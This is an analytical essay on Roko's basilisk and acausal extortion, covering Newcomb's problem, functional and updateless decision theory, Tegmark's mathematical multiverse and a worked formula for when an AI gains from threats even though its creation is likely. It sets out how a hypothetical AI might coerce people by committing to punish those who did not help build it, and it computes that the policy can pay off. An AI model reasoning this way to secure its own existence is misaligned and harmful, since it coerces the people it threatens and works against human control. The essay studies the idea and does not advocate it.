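# Does a future AI's wish to secure its own creation make its acausal threats matter when its creation is already likely?

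## The argument and the ideas it relies on

An acausal threat is a threat that works only because its target predicts or reasons about the threatener, who sends no message. In the best-known example, people today foresee that a future AI, once built, will punish those who knew it was possible and did not help build it. Some of them may then help to escape the punishment, in which case the AI will have influenced its own past without sending anything back. This idea, usually called "Roko's basilisk", first appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and people have argued about it ever since.

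One reply to the idea of acausal threats from a future AI is that an AI somebody will very probably build anyway gains nothing by threatening anyone. The counter-argument is that such an AI would still gain by existing in a larger share of all possible worlds, so it would still have an incentive to threaten people. This counter-argument is a couple of sentences long in the forum thread where it came up, and it relies on a good deal of decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) that the people in the thread mostly took for granted.

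### Newcomb's problem and three ways of choosing

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone, or take both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the player and forecast the choice. If it forecast that the player would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it forecast that the player would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The predictor has since gone away and nothing can now change what the boxes hold. (It need not be supernatural. It might be a good psychologist, or a computer that runs a simulation of the player.)

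Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act whose causal effects are best. Taking the second box cannot remove a million dollars from the first. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the first yields $1,000,000. If it is not there, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the first yields nothing. Taking both yields $1,000 more in either case, so a CDT player takes both. Because the predictor foresees this, CDT players nearly always get only $1,000. Defenders of CDT do not think this refutes the theory. They hold that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that a player who finds the first box empty never had a million available to take. CDT remains the most popular theory among people who work on decision theory.

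Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is the rule of choosing as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. The predictor made its forecast by working out what the player's procedure would produce, and the player is now running the same procedure. Under FDT, the player should therefore choose the output that gives the best result when it determines both the forecast and the choice. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. One box is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is worth $990,000 on average and both are worth $11,000. This calculation applies only when the predictor's accuracy comes from working out the procedure's output. If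 the predictor relied on hair colour, which merely happened to correlate with people's choices, the procedure's output would not affect the forecast, and an FDT player would take both boxes. Much of the forum debate uses the older name timeless decision theory, which refers to a similar, earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's.

An agent is updateless if it chooses the policy that looks best from its prior beliefs, without first conditioning on what it has observed. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the player to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that starts from the observation that the million is there takes both boxes, since the extra $1,000 is free. Because the predictor expects that, such an agent will hardly ever see a full box. An updateless player compares whole policies as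 if it had not yet looked. Leaving the $1,000 behind even with the million in view brings in the million nearly every time, so the player sticks to that policy and gives up the $1,000. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed a theory of this kind on LessWrong in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to give the same answer in the transparent version, and people often treat updatelessness and FDT as a package, but an agent could in principle have one without the other. The difference matters a lot for the present question because an AI that finds that it exists is rather like the player who sees the full box. It already has what it wanted, and it may or may not still follow the policy at a loss to itself.

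### Roko's post

*Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia article, dates the original post to 23 July 2010. In that post, titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent AI might commit itself in advance to punishing everyone who had heard of it before it existed and had not worked to bring it about. His own example was the narrower case of punishing people who knew about threats to human survival and gave less than all of their disposable income towards reducing them.

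Roko argued that even a benevolent AI might make such threats. He had in mind a machine that would carry out what Yudkowsky called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through better. Such a machine would do enormous good, and people would die during any delay in building it. If a threat could bring it into existence earlier, or in more possible worlds, then on a utilitarian calculation the good might outweigh the suffering of the people the AI punished. Roko thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument, since they could best predict what it would do. He meant this as a criticism, and concluded that if an AI built to serve human values would behave this way, nobody should build one.

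The name came from a 1988 science-fiction story by David Langford, in which an image called a basilisk kills people who look at it. Similarly, the argument supposedly endangers anyone who hears it.

Most of the LessWrong users who commented rejected the argument, chiefly on the ground that an AI which already exists would only waste resources by punishing people for the past. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, answered with an angry comment, deleted the post along with its discussion, and banned the subject for several years. This had the opposite of the intended effect. Other websites, RationalWiki above all, took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed Roko, and with the original gone there was little around to correct them. By 2014 the magazine *Slate* was presenting the idea to general readers as the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky wrote that year that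 he had never thought Roko was right. He had deleted the post, he said, because some unknown variant might do harm and because reading it could do nobody any good. (He also held from the beginning that a sensible agent ignores blackmail of this sort.)

So the ban is poor evidence about how many people accepted the argument, and the comments under the post suggest that few did. Even so, Raemon (2023) reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user still arrived at LessWrong with a post on Roko's basilisk or something like it. Raemon acknowledged that the puzzle is tricky but gave "no" as the short answer to whether one should worry.

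### The exchange about an AI that is already likely

Some time after Raemon's post, a LessWrong user opened a question thread on whether acausal extortion works, and participants in the thread refer to that post. The asker wanted a single, reasonably clear reason to dismiss acausal extortion that would hold however far a person had already followed the reasoning. It also had to be more persuasive than the usual reasons for not paying "Pascal's mugger", a stranger who asks for your wallet in return for a minute chance of an astronomical reward.

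Unlike Roko's AI, the asker's AI need not be benevolent. Whatever an AI's goals are, it can generally do more to achieve them if it exists, so it values being created in more worlds, or sooner, as a means to those goals. We can call this a creation incentive. The asker described it as a predictable preference for an AI. This makes the argument much more general than Roko's, since it doesn't depend on anyone succeeding in giving an AI humanity's values.

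One commenter at first tried to restate the problem without anything acausal in it. In this version, each builder contributes for fear that the others will build a machine that punishes those who held back, which is an ordinary coordination failure. The commenter thought it was also a slightly silly one, because the builders would first have to agree to build only AIs that punish, when they could build some other kind. The asker replied that this missed the point. The concern was that an AI would want people now to hasten its creation or make it more probable, whether or not any builder had intended to make an AI that wanted this. The commenter replied that wanting to exist does not imply extortion, and then made three further points, only one of which the asker's final reply answers.

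The first is about an AI that nobody ever builds. A person can reason about it and even imagine it reasoning in return, so people can still think about it after deciding not to build it. But the commenter says this situation is very close to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that one should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, and a standard objection is that one can imagine other gods who would punish that bet. Similarly, there are endlessly many possible AIs that respond to people's conduct in different ways. Whatever importance they have for a person's choices has to be divided among them, so any one that the person happens to think of gets very little.

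The asker replied that people will probably build the AI in question, and that its wish to exist breaks the symmetry. A god who punishes unbelievers seems no likelier than a god who punishes believers, but an AI that would prefer to have been created is much likelier than one that would prefer not to have been.

The commenter accepted the supposition but drew a different conclusion from it, that the acausal part of the story is unimportant. If a dangerous AI is coming, its arrival matters far more than any acausal dealings with it, because it will act on the world by physical means and can learn about people by observing them.

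The asker suggested that one person might be unable to prevent the AI's creation but still able to influence whether it has an acausal incentive to harm them. The commenter replied that someone who cannot affect the AI's creation cannot affect its supposed acausal incentives either, because the two are "one and the same". The reasoning seems to be that the AI's only motive for threatening someone is the difference the threat might make to whether it comes to exist. If that person can make no such difference, the threat would achieve nothing, so the AI has no motive to make it.

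The rest of the argument depends on the asker's reply that an AI would want to increase the probability of its creation "even if it's already likely", and even though its creation is certain in the worlds where it already exists. By probability the asker meant the proportion of the mathematical universe in which the AI exists. This refers to the hypothesis, associated with the physicist Max Tegmark, that every mathematical structure exists and that our universe is one of them. ("Mathematical multiverse" is a clearer name, since "universe" also refers to our own.) Under this hypothesis, an AI is created in some worlds and not in others, and the worlds where it is created have a certain measure, which is a weight given to a possible world or set of worlds and used like a probability.

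In the thread, the asker quoted the commenter's concession that the comparison with Pascal's wager no longer applies if the AI is likely, and disagreed. The reply actually answers the claim before that concession, that a person with no power over the AI's creation has no power over its incentives. If creation were one event with one outcome, a person might have no influence on it. But if creation is an amount spread over many worlds, a person who cannot affect whether the AI arrives at all might still change that amount slightly, and the AI might still care about the change.

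The commenter had added that defiance still makes sense for anyone with some influence on the outcome, because it makes blackmail work less often. The asker agreed, other things being equal, but thought that a severe enough punishment might leave no choice but to give in.

### The reply as a chain of premises

The asker's sentence carries the whole route from what an AI wants to what a person should take into account, and most of the steps are unstated. Written out, with "baseline measure" for the measure of worlds in which the AI is created if it has no policy of threatening, they run like this:

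1. Existing in more measure serves the AI's goals.
2. Acausal threats can raise the measure in which the AI exists.
3. A high baseline measure does not remove the gain from raising it further.
4. The AI would follow through, which means actually carrying out the punishment once it exists.
5. The target's choice affects whether the AI punishes the target.
6. So the threat is decision-relevant: it is able to change which act is best for the target.

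The asker states premises 1 and 3 more or less outright. Premise 1 is the creation incentive, put in terms of measure. It assumes that the AI takes into account what happens in worlds other than its own, which it must do for the asker's reference to a proportion to make sense. Premise 3 is meant to answer the objection that an AI likely to exist has no use for threats. Even if the AI is likely to exist, there are some worlds in which nobody builds it, and it can't infer from its certainty about its own world how many of the others contain it.

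Premise 2 requires that in some worlds somebody foresees the threat and helps because of it, and that this help affects whether the AI comes to exist. In a later post, the asker had the AI reason that people who imagine it will be more likely to help if they realise it will look for them and punish them according to how little they helped. This would increase the proportion of worlds in which an AI is having this thought.

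Premises 1 to 3 are about the AI's incentive, and they could all be true without giving a person today any reason to act differently. Suppose a town puts up speed cameras. It has fewer accidents if drivers believe the cameras work, even if most drivers already keep to the limit. But a driver deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether the cameras are switched on and whether the fines go to the people who were speeding, and the town's benefit from being believed doesn't settle either question. Premise 4 corresponds to the cameras being on. Premise 5 corresponds to the fines going to the right people, and it fails if the AI would punish everyone, no one, or people chosen for reasons unrelated to whether they helped.

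Newcomb's problem is meant to support premise 4, and the asker made the comparison explicitly elsewhere in the thread. The AI is the player, and the human thinking about it is the predictor, though a far from perfect one. The human's thoughts about what the AI will do stand in for the predictor's simulation. Carrying out the punishment is like giving up the $1,000, a small sacrifice the AI makes because it is the kind of agent that makes it. The help it received from people who foresaw this is like the million. An AI that followed CDT would not punish anyone, since by then punishment could not affect whether it came to exist, and a person who knew that it followed CDT could disregard the threat. The argument therefore needs an AI that uses something like FDT, and probably an updateless one, since by the time it has to punish anyone it can see that it exists.

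The comparison is loose in one respect, because a human target isn't bound by a fixed rule as Newcomb's predictor is. The predictor has nothing at stake and fills the box for players it foresees will take only that box. The target can foresee that the AI will punish and still decline to help, which is like a predictor foreseeing a one-box player and leaving the box empty anyway. Whether threats raise the AI's measure, as premise 2 states, depends on what targets do when they foresee one. Newcomb's problem doesn't address this, because it stipulates the predictor's behaviour.

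The conclusion is more modest than it may sound, because a decision-relevant threat is only one that a person has reason to consider. The case against helping to build a machine that punishes people can still outweigh it, and so can the case for refusing threats as a matter of policy.

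## Deciding what it means to raise the measure of worlds containing an AI

The asker's argument requires that a threat could increase an AI's measure. Each possible world *x* has a weight *w(x)*, and the AI's measure *M* is the sum of *w(x)* over the worlds that contain it. *M* could therefore be larger because some of those worlds had larger weights or because more worlds contained the AI. Decisions mostly affect which worlds contain the AI. It is a mistake to picture helping to build the AI as creating extra worlds or making some worlds weigh more than before.

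There is much less agreement about what the weights represent. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai (2009) considered four answers. The weights might be beliefs about which possible world is the only real one, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, degrees to which worlds are real (sometimes called "reality fluid"), or degrees to which one cares about them. He found all four arbitrary, because weights assigned before any observation should express total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights carries information that must have come from somewhere. Quantum mechanics suggests another answer, which Dai does not list separately. How well the asker's argument works depends on which of these the weights represent.

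### Credence about a single world

On the most ordinary reading, there is one real world, and the measure of the worlds containing the AI is the probability that ours will contain it. People can raise that probability by ordinary means, such as donating to a laboratory that is building the AI. If a donation raises the laboratory's chance of success from 90% to 91%, it raises the AI's measure by one percentage point.

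An AI that already exists has a credence of 1 that somebody created it, which can't go higher. If the AI judges its options by what it now believes, it has nothing to gain under this reading of measure, and the asker's remark that it would want to be more probable even where its creation is certain means nothing.

This doesn't apply to an updateless AI, because it compares policies from a prior in which the probability of its creation is less than 1, and a policy of threatening could raise that probability. The "other worlds" are then only ways the one real world might have turned out, and the AI counts them because of how it makes decisions. So the argument can work without a multiverse, but only for an AI that reasons in this unusual way.

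### Branch weight in many-worlds quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics gives each possible outcome of an event a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of seeing that outcome. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens in its own branch of reality, and the squared amplitude is the branch's weight. Tegmark's *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) describes the whole branching process as deterministic when seen from outside, while an observer inside it sees only one outcome at a time and experiences the result as chance. If the observer uses a quantum device to generate a very long string of bits, every possible string turns up in some branch, and almost all the resulting observers find that their string looks random.

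An action can change what happens in the branches that grow out of the present moment, but not their total weight. Suppose people will build the AI in 90% of those branches, by weight, and one more competent engineer would make it 92%. By joining, that engineer raises the AI's measure by two percentage points through ordinary cause and effect. The engineer cannot causally affect branches that split off last year, and the decision to join can affect them only in the sense that FDT recognises, if people in those branches are running the same decision procedure.

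This reading suits the asker fairly well, because the other branches that may or may not contain the AI are as real as the AI's own branch.

But a high credence that somebody will build the AI is different from a high branch weight. Matolcsi (2026) points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that when he gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, he is clearly not reporting a quantum probability, since he has no idea how much quantum events affect the weather. Similarly, a forecaster who gives the AI a 90% chance of being built might think that it will exist in 90% of branches. Or the forecaster might think that its existence depends entirely on whether some method of building it works, which is the same in every branch, and be 90% sure that it does. The second kind of forecaster expects the AI to exist in nearly all branches or nearly none, and in either case a threat could hardly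 increase that share.

### Simplicity weight over mathematical structures

The asker spoke of a proportion of the mathematical universe, which includes many more worlds than quantum branches. Tegmark's argument for these worlds starts from the premise that an external reality exists wholly independent of humans. A complete description of that reality would have to make sense to aliens or supercomputers that share none of our concepts, so it could not contain words that depend on human understanding, which Tegmark calls "baggage". Removing the baggage leaves a mathematical structure, which is a set of abstract entities with relations between them. A tiny example has two elements and the addition table 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0. Renaming the elements "even" and "odd" leaves the structure the same, because the labels are not part of it.

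Tegmark concludes that our world is a structure of this kind, not merely described by one. He then takes up the physicist John Wheeler's question of why these particular equations, and not others, describe our world. Tegmark answers that all mathematical structures exist on equal terms, in a mathematical multiverse he calls Level IV. Level I consists of regions of space too distant for their light to have reached us, Level II of regions where the constants of physics differ, and Level III of the branches of quantum mechanics.

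If structures exist "on equal terms", the share of worlds containing the AI is undefined until someone supplies weights. Presumably infinitely many structures contain the AI and infinitely many do not, so counting cannot compare them. For example, if you list the whole numbers in the usual order, half the entries are even, but if you repeatedly list two odd numbers and then one even number, only a third are even, although every number still appears exactly once. Tegmark grants that the measure problem is open, but notes that cosmologists have not solved it even for Level II, so he does not think it counts specially against Level IV. That may be a fair defence of the multiverse, but it leaves the share undefined.

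The usual remedy is to weight worlds by simplicity. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it a program whose bits come from coin flips. The measure of a string of bits is the probability that the machine outputs that string, as the programmer Hal Finney explains in his *Summary of UDASSA*. The chance of hitting on one particular program of *n* bits is 2^−*n*. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the total for a string *x* as

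m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where the sum runs over every program *p* that outputs *x* and then halts, and |*p*| is the length of *p*. The shortest program contributes most, so a world's weight is roughly 2 to the minus the length of its shortest description. A world that takes 20 more bits to describe weighs about a millionth as much. The machine accepts no program that forms the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1 even with infinitely many worlds. Proportions now make sense.

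A small example shows how a decision can raise an AI's measure under these weights. World A has a 10-bit program, so its weight is 2^−10, or 4/4096. World B has a 12-bit program, so its weight is 2^−12, or 1/4096. World B contains a decision procedure, D, and contains the AI only if D outputs "help". World A contains the AI whatever D outputs.

| Output of D | World A (weight 4/4096) | World B (weight 1/4096) | The AI's measure |
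|---|---|---|---|
| "help" | AI | AI | 5/4096 |
| "refuse" | AI | no AI | 4/4096 |

The AI's measure is a quarter larger if D outputs "help". D's output doesn't change either program's length or weight. It only determines whether World B is on the list of worlds that contain the AI.

One more assumption makes this an acausal threat. Let D output "help" exactly when it foresees that the AI would punish refusers, and let the AI follow the same policy wherever it exists. If the policy is to punish, D foresees that and helps, and the AI's measure is 5/4096. Without the policy it is 4/4096, which is the baseline measure. The AI in World A can't send anything to World B, yet the policy it shares with its possible counterpart there makes a difference to what World B contains. (How much that is worth to the AI, and whether an AI sitting in World A would care about World B at all, are separate questions.)

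Some people weight experiences instead of worlds. Dai first proposed this approach, called UDASSA, on a mailing list about theories on which everything exists. It combines the universal distribution, which is the coin-flip weighting just described, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under this assumption, you should think of your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, each with its own weight. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, treats the distribution as a theory of what exists and the assumption as roughly a theory of what we can know about our place in it.

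In UDASSA, the measure of an experience comes from the programs that output it. Advocates generally suppose that the shortest of these programs has one part that generates a world and another that finds the observer in it. The second part also adds to the program's length, so a mind that is easier to locate has more measure. Advocates also tend to think that a mind running on a computer with circuits two atoms thick has twice the measure of the same mind on circuits one atom thick, though it is very hard to establish what the shortest programs would be.

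If that is right, an AI could raise its UDASSA measure by copying itself or thickening its circuits, without help from anyone in the past. But an extra copy in a world the AI already controls may do little for its goals, so UDASSA measure can't quite be the quantity the creation incentive is about.

On Tegmark's hypothesis, every computer simulation already exists because it corresponds to a mathematical structure. He doubts that running a simulation makes it exist "more", and he thinks it would be absurd for the reality of a simulated world to depend on whether a memory stick describing it exists somewhere. An AI is also a program, so by the same reasoning it exists as a mathematical structure even if no one ever writes it, and building it could not make it exist more in that sense. Building it does add a machine that runs the program and can act on the world around it. *M* therefore has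 to be the weight of the worlds where somebody builds the AI, not the weight of the AI's own program.

### Whether a choice can raise anything in a fixed structure

Tegmark's account also provides the most obvious objection. Mathematical structures exist outside time, nobody creates or destroys them, and their relations never change. He compares the history of a world to an entire videotape, not a single frame. If so, World B either contains the AI or it doesn't, and D can't change which.

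D's choice can determine whether World B contains the AI without changing what World B contains. The structure never goes from lacking the AI to having it. Similarly, a chess program's code fixes its move in a given position, and anyone with enough patience could work the move out in advance. The program still arrives at that move by comparing the consequences of the alternatives and selecting the one that comes out ahead. Likewise, whether World B contains the AI is as fixed as the trillionth digit of pi, but D's deliberation is part of the calculation that fixes it.

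Leuenberger considers the same worry: how can an agent influence strings of bits that a computer and its program have already determined? He replies only that readers should treat this the way they treat free will when they think of themselves scientifically. I think this points to the stronger part of the answer, which is that the objection would also rule out any influence through ordinary human choices.

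If physics is deterministic, a single universe is just as fixed as a mathematical one. The objection would then imply that an engineer who spends ten years building the AI has no effect on whether it exists, and that locking a door has no effect on whether burglars get in.

A technical difficulty remains, because FDT has to compare what would follow from each of D's two outputs. If D in fact outputs "help", then "D outputs 'refuse'" is a mathematical falsehood, like 7 × 8 = 54, and there is no generally accepted theory of how to reason from such suppositions. The example obscures this by stipulating what World B would contain in each case. CDT has less trouble, since D's output is an event inside World B that causes the AI's creation there. The difficulty becomes serious when the link runs between worlds, as it does from the AI's policy in World A to D's forecast in World B.

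In the quantum case, how a person decides affects the total weight of the branches in which they help create the AI. Another objection is that every choice is made somewhere, so some counterpart always decides the opposite and the total stays the same. Each choice probably is made in some branches, but the weights of those branches can differ enormously. Someone who thinks the matter through and firmly refuses will have counterparts who help because a stray quantum event changed something in their brains, but those counterparts will have very little weight. Someone who let a quantum coin decide would help in half the branches.

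In the mathematical multiverse, the premise is false for a deterministic procedure such as D. Tegmark stresses that his hypothesis does not make every imaginable universe real, because people can imagine many things that have no consistent mathematical definition. One example is a world in which D runs correctly on the same inputs and produces a different output. Some worlds surely contain something that resembles D and outputs the opposite, but that is a different procedure, and D's output doesn't determine what it does.

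### How much depends on the choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and there are infinitely many universal Turing machines to choose from. Scott Alexander, who defends Tegmark's view in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, concedes that it is unclear how the universe would pick a programming language. Dai made the same complaint about the universal distribution, which contains information about which machine was used, with no explanation of where that information came from.

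Suppose we switch to a machine on which World A takes 12 bits and World B takes 10. The AI's measure is now 1/4096 if D refuses and 5/4096 if D helps. The worlds and the decision are the same, but helping now makes the measure five times as large, whereas on the previous machine it raised the measure by a quarter.

The standard reply is that a world's weights on two universal machines can differ only by a bounded factor. One machine can imitate another by running a translation program, and if that program is *c* bits long, every world's weight on the imitating machine is at least 2^−*c* times its weight on the other. The Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* entry states such a bound for the theory as a whole. With enough evidence, people who start from different machines also come to make the same predictions. Matolcsi answers that nobody has unlimited evidence when actually making a decision. On some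 convoluted machine, a very short program encodes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room right now, and knowing that the error is finite doesn't help a person decide whether to open the door. A 100-bit translation program allows weights to differ by a factor of about 10^30.

This is a bigger problem for the asker than for an ordinary forecaster. A forecaster updates on evidence, which removes the differences between machines. An updateless AI doesn't condition its weights on what it has seen, so any arbitrary extra weight its starting language gave World B over World A stays in its calculations permanently.

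In the two-world example, the language affects only the size of the increase, because D's help raises the AI's measure on any machine that gives World B some weight. But if helping can backfire in some worlds, the direction of the effect may also depend on the language. Suppose we add a World C, with an 11-bit program and so a weight of 2/4096, in which D's clumsy help attracts attention and the authorities shut the project down. World C contains the AI only if D refuses. The AI's measure is then 5/4096 if D helps and 6/4096 if D refuses, so helping lowers it. On a machine where World C's program takes 13 bits, the figures are 5/4096 and 4.5/4096, so helping raises it.

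Simplicity weights also exclude worlds that no program can compute. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) discussed a thought experiment of Dai's about halting oracles, devices that could tell whether any given program would ever stop. No computer program can do this in general, so the universal distribution gives worlds with such devices a probability of zero. Finney concluded that unless we are absolutely certain such devices can't exist, we should hesitate to base a theory of the multiverse on the universal distribution. Tegmark conjectures that only computable structures exist, in which case the distribution would not exclude anything that exists. Without that conjecture, an AI's simplicity-weighted measure covers only the computable part of the mathematical universe.

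### Measure as a degree of caring

Dai leaned towards the last answer on his list, that all possible worlds are real and the weights represent how much one cares about each. An agent making a decision multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results, so a factor called "probability" could just as well be part of the value. Arbitrary weights are also less of a problem on this reading, since people may care about whatever they like.

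Finney and Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, discuss a case that distinguishes the two ideas. Finney considers someone who may be one of 91 people or may be alone, and who reasonably expects to be in the larger group. He suggests that this person might still ignore that expectation when choosing, and pick whatever did best by the measure of the outcomes they cared about. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai eventually gave up UDASSA in favour of his updateless theory.

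A more radical version of the caring view denies that worlds have any objective measure. Its adherents care more about worlds with simple laws, perhaps because they find them more beautiful, so they make the same choices as someone who thinks simple worlds are more probable. One objection is that people could then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes their way. Dai replied in the comments under his post that people don't actually care this way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds were real would not start putting all their money into lottery tickets.

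On this reading, a decision can raise an AI's measure in the same way as before. D's output determines whether World B contains the AI, and if it does, the AI's measure rises by World B's weight. But if the weights are degrees of caring, they depend on who is doing the caring, so there is no single answer to how large a share of worlds contains the AI. An AI that cares a great deal about World B gains a lot from being there, while one that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing. A human target may give World B a different weight than the AI does. Leuenberger's formulas, which are based on simplicity, have a similar feature. The weight one mind gives another is roughly 2^-n, where n is the number of bits needed to describe the second mind given the first, so each mind gives the most weight to the minds most like it.

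The AI also cannot raise its measure by deciding to care more about the worlds that already contain it, just as a person cannot get rich by deciding to value their savings at a billion dollars. The AI judges any change to its values by the values it has now.

Even a probability that seems factual can depend on how someone values repetition. Matolcsi uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory after each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses whether to get a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads or if a random number between 0 and 1 is below *p*. The *p* at which she is indifferent is supposed to be her probability of heads. If two forgotten chocolates are exactly twice as good as one, that probability is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, it is about 0.382. Similarly, how much an AI values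 a second world much like its own depends on its goals. For example, if it only wants some theorem proved somewhere, the second world adds nothing once the theorem is proved in the first.

### Whether the mathematical multiverse deserves any weight

There may be no mathematical multiverse, because Tegmark's step from an independent reality to a mathematical one is weak. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts his premise, and even accepts that all pure mathematical structures exist, but argues that it follows only that the physical world instantiates a structure, not that it is one. A chessboard, for example, has an eight-by-eight arrangement but is not itself an arrangement. If worlds are like chessboards, most structures may have no corresponding world. Tegmark would reply that anything a world has beyond its structure has no observable effects. That might be a reason not to talk about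 the extra ingredient, but it hardly shows that every structure has a corresponding world.

Physicists generally don't treat the idea as part of physics. *The sounds of science* (2024) calls the Level IV multiverse a possible source of inspiration and entertainment but "far removed from normal science". The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga, in a comment reproduced in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, objects that the hypothesis predicts most observers would be "Boltzmann brains", minds that random fluctuations throw together for a moment. Tegmark uses the same consideration to rule out particular structures as candidates for our world. Whether it counts against the whole collection depends on how the structures are weighted.

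In 2025 two LessWrong users argued about whether the mathematical multiverse hypothesis should affect decisions, and in particular whether a superintelligent AI would take it seriously. The sceptic saw no direct reason to believe it, and suspected that people who do are mistaking a useful way of reasoning for a feature of the world. The defender answered that we can't rule out that the multiverse exists or that we ought to care about all of it, so we must give it some weight. The defender also argued that the whole multiverse is simpler than its individual members. Tegmark makes the same argument, with the example that a large whole number takes many digits to write down, but a very short program can list every whole number.

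The sceptic called this circular. If one measures simplicity by how hard something is to program on a certain machine, running every program for that machine will look simple. The sceptic also thought that the extra information needed to say where in the collection we are roughly cancels the gain in simplicity. The defender replied that any notion of simplicity would give the same result unless it explicitly penalised size, and that such a penalty seems out of place because our own universe is already so large. The defender also asked how even a superintelligence could rule out the hypothesis, since no observation seems to count against it. The sceptic gave hypotheses of this kind roughly a one in three chance, expected a superintelligence to be able to dismiss them if they were wrong, and reported moving slightly towards the defender's view.

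One in three is too high to ignore, so the exchange doesn't support dropping the multiverse from the argument. The sceptic's stronger objection to the asker's case is that agents that spend effort on the whole multiverse would tend to lose out, in any given universe, to agents that care only about that universe, and people here are likely to meet the second kind. The asker's argument depends on how much weight the AI would give to other worlds, and people today can only guess at that. Matolcsi prefers not to assign probabilities to this sort of question. He asks which action is at stake, and for most purposes acts as though he lived in an ordinary material world outside any simulation.

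If there is no mathematical multiverse, the arithmetic of the two-world example still holds for an updateless AI. The weights 2^−10 and 2^−12 become the prior probabilities that World A or World B is the real one, and a policy that leads D to help still makes the AI's creation a quarter more probable in that prior. For an AI that updates on what it sees, that increase disappears once it learns that it exists, unless there are quantum branches or other real worlds for it to care about.

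## Calculating what an AI gains when its creation is already likely

In the two-world example, a policy of punishing people who refuse to help raised the AI's measure from 4/4096 to 5/4096. The AI gains World B, but it has to punish refusers in World A too, where it would have existed anyway. If the AI loses the same amount by punishing in each world, the policy benefits it as long as that loss is less than a fifth of the value it places on existing in a world.

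The same comparison works for any number of worlds. For now, we assume that the AI values its total measure and would follow through, although both assumptions are open to doubt.

### The formula

In a later post, the asker argued that the resources needed for punishment would deter an AI only if it valued them more than the increase in its share of possible worlds. The post did not put this into symbols, so the new model below makes the comparison exact.

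Take all the worlds that resemble ours up to the present, and let their total weight be 1. Then let

- m0 be the AI's baseline measure;
- m1 be its measure if it has a policy of threatening;
- V be how much more the AI values a world with itself in it than the same world without;
- c be the cost of punishing people in one world, in the same units as V;
- r be the share of the AI's worlds in which punishment falls due.

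Without the policy, the AI's existence is worth m0·V to it. With the policy it is worth m1·V, but in a share r of its worlds the AI also pays c, which comes to m1·r·c in total. Subtracting the first case from the second gives the value of the policy:

(m1 − m0)V − m1·r·c

The AI gains from its threats only in the worlds where it exists because of them, but it bears the loss from punishing in every world where punishment is due, including all those where it would have existed without threatening anyone.

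Threats can cause the AI's creation only in worlds that would otherwise lack it, which have a measure of 1 − m0. If threats succeed in a fraction f of those worlds, then m1 = m0 + f(1 − m0), and the gain term becomes f(1 − m0)V. The gain is therefore proportional to 1 − m0 and shrinks as the AI's creation becomes more likely.

The result is the same even if worlds resembling ours are a tiny part of the mathematical multiverse. If they had a billionth of its total weight, both terms would be a billion times smaller, and the policy would be worthwhile in exactly the same cases.

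### Some numbers

Let V be 1, so that c is a fraction of what a whole world is worth to the AI, and let c be 10^−12, or a trillionth. An AI that expected to use the energy of a hundred billion stars would then use a tenth of one star's output for punishment, which seems like a generous estimate. Let r be 1, because in nearly any world where people build the AI, it could find someone who had heard of the threat and refused.

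Finally, let f be 10^−5, so that threats lead to the AI's creation in one in 100,000 of the worlds that would otherwise lack it. f could have this value if the threat led people to help in one in 100 of those worlds, and their help made the difference in one in 1,000 of those cases. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the values only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Baseline measure | Remainder | Gain term | Cost term | Value of the policy |
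|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10^−6 | 9 × 10^−13 | about 10^−6 |
| 0.999999 | 10^−6 | 10^−11 | about 10^−12 | about 9 × 10^−12 |
| 1 − 10^−7 | 10^−7 | 10^−12 | about 10^−12 | about 0 |
| 1 − 10^−8 | 10^−8 | 10^−13 | about 10^−12 | about −9 × 10^−13 |

At a baseline measure of 0.9, the gain is about a million times the cost. At 0.999999, the gain is 100,000 times smaller but still ten times the cost. At 1 − 10^−8, the cost is ten times the gain. The policy breaks even when the remainder (1 minus the baseline measure) is roughly r·c/(f·V), which here is 10^−7.

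So the asker is right that an AI can gain from threats when its creation is already likely. The reply that such an AI has nothing to gain holds only if its creation is so close to certain that the remaining chance of failure doesn't justify the resources needed for punishment. A one-in-ten-million chance of failure is far smaller than people usually have in mind when they call something likely.

### A person who cannot prevent the AI's creation

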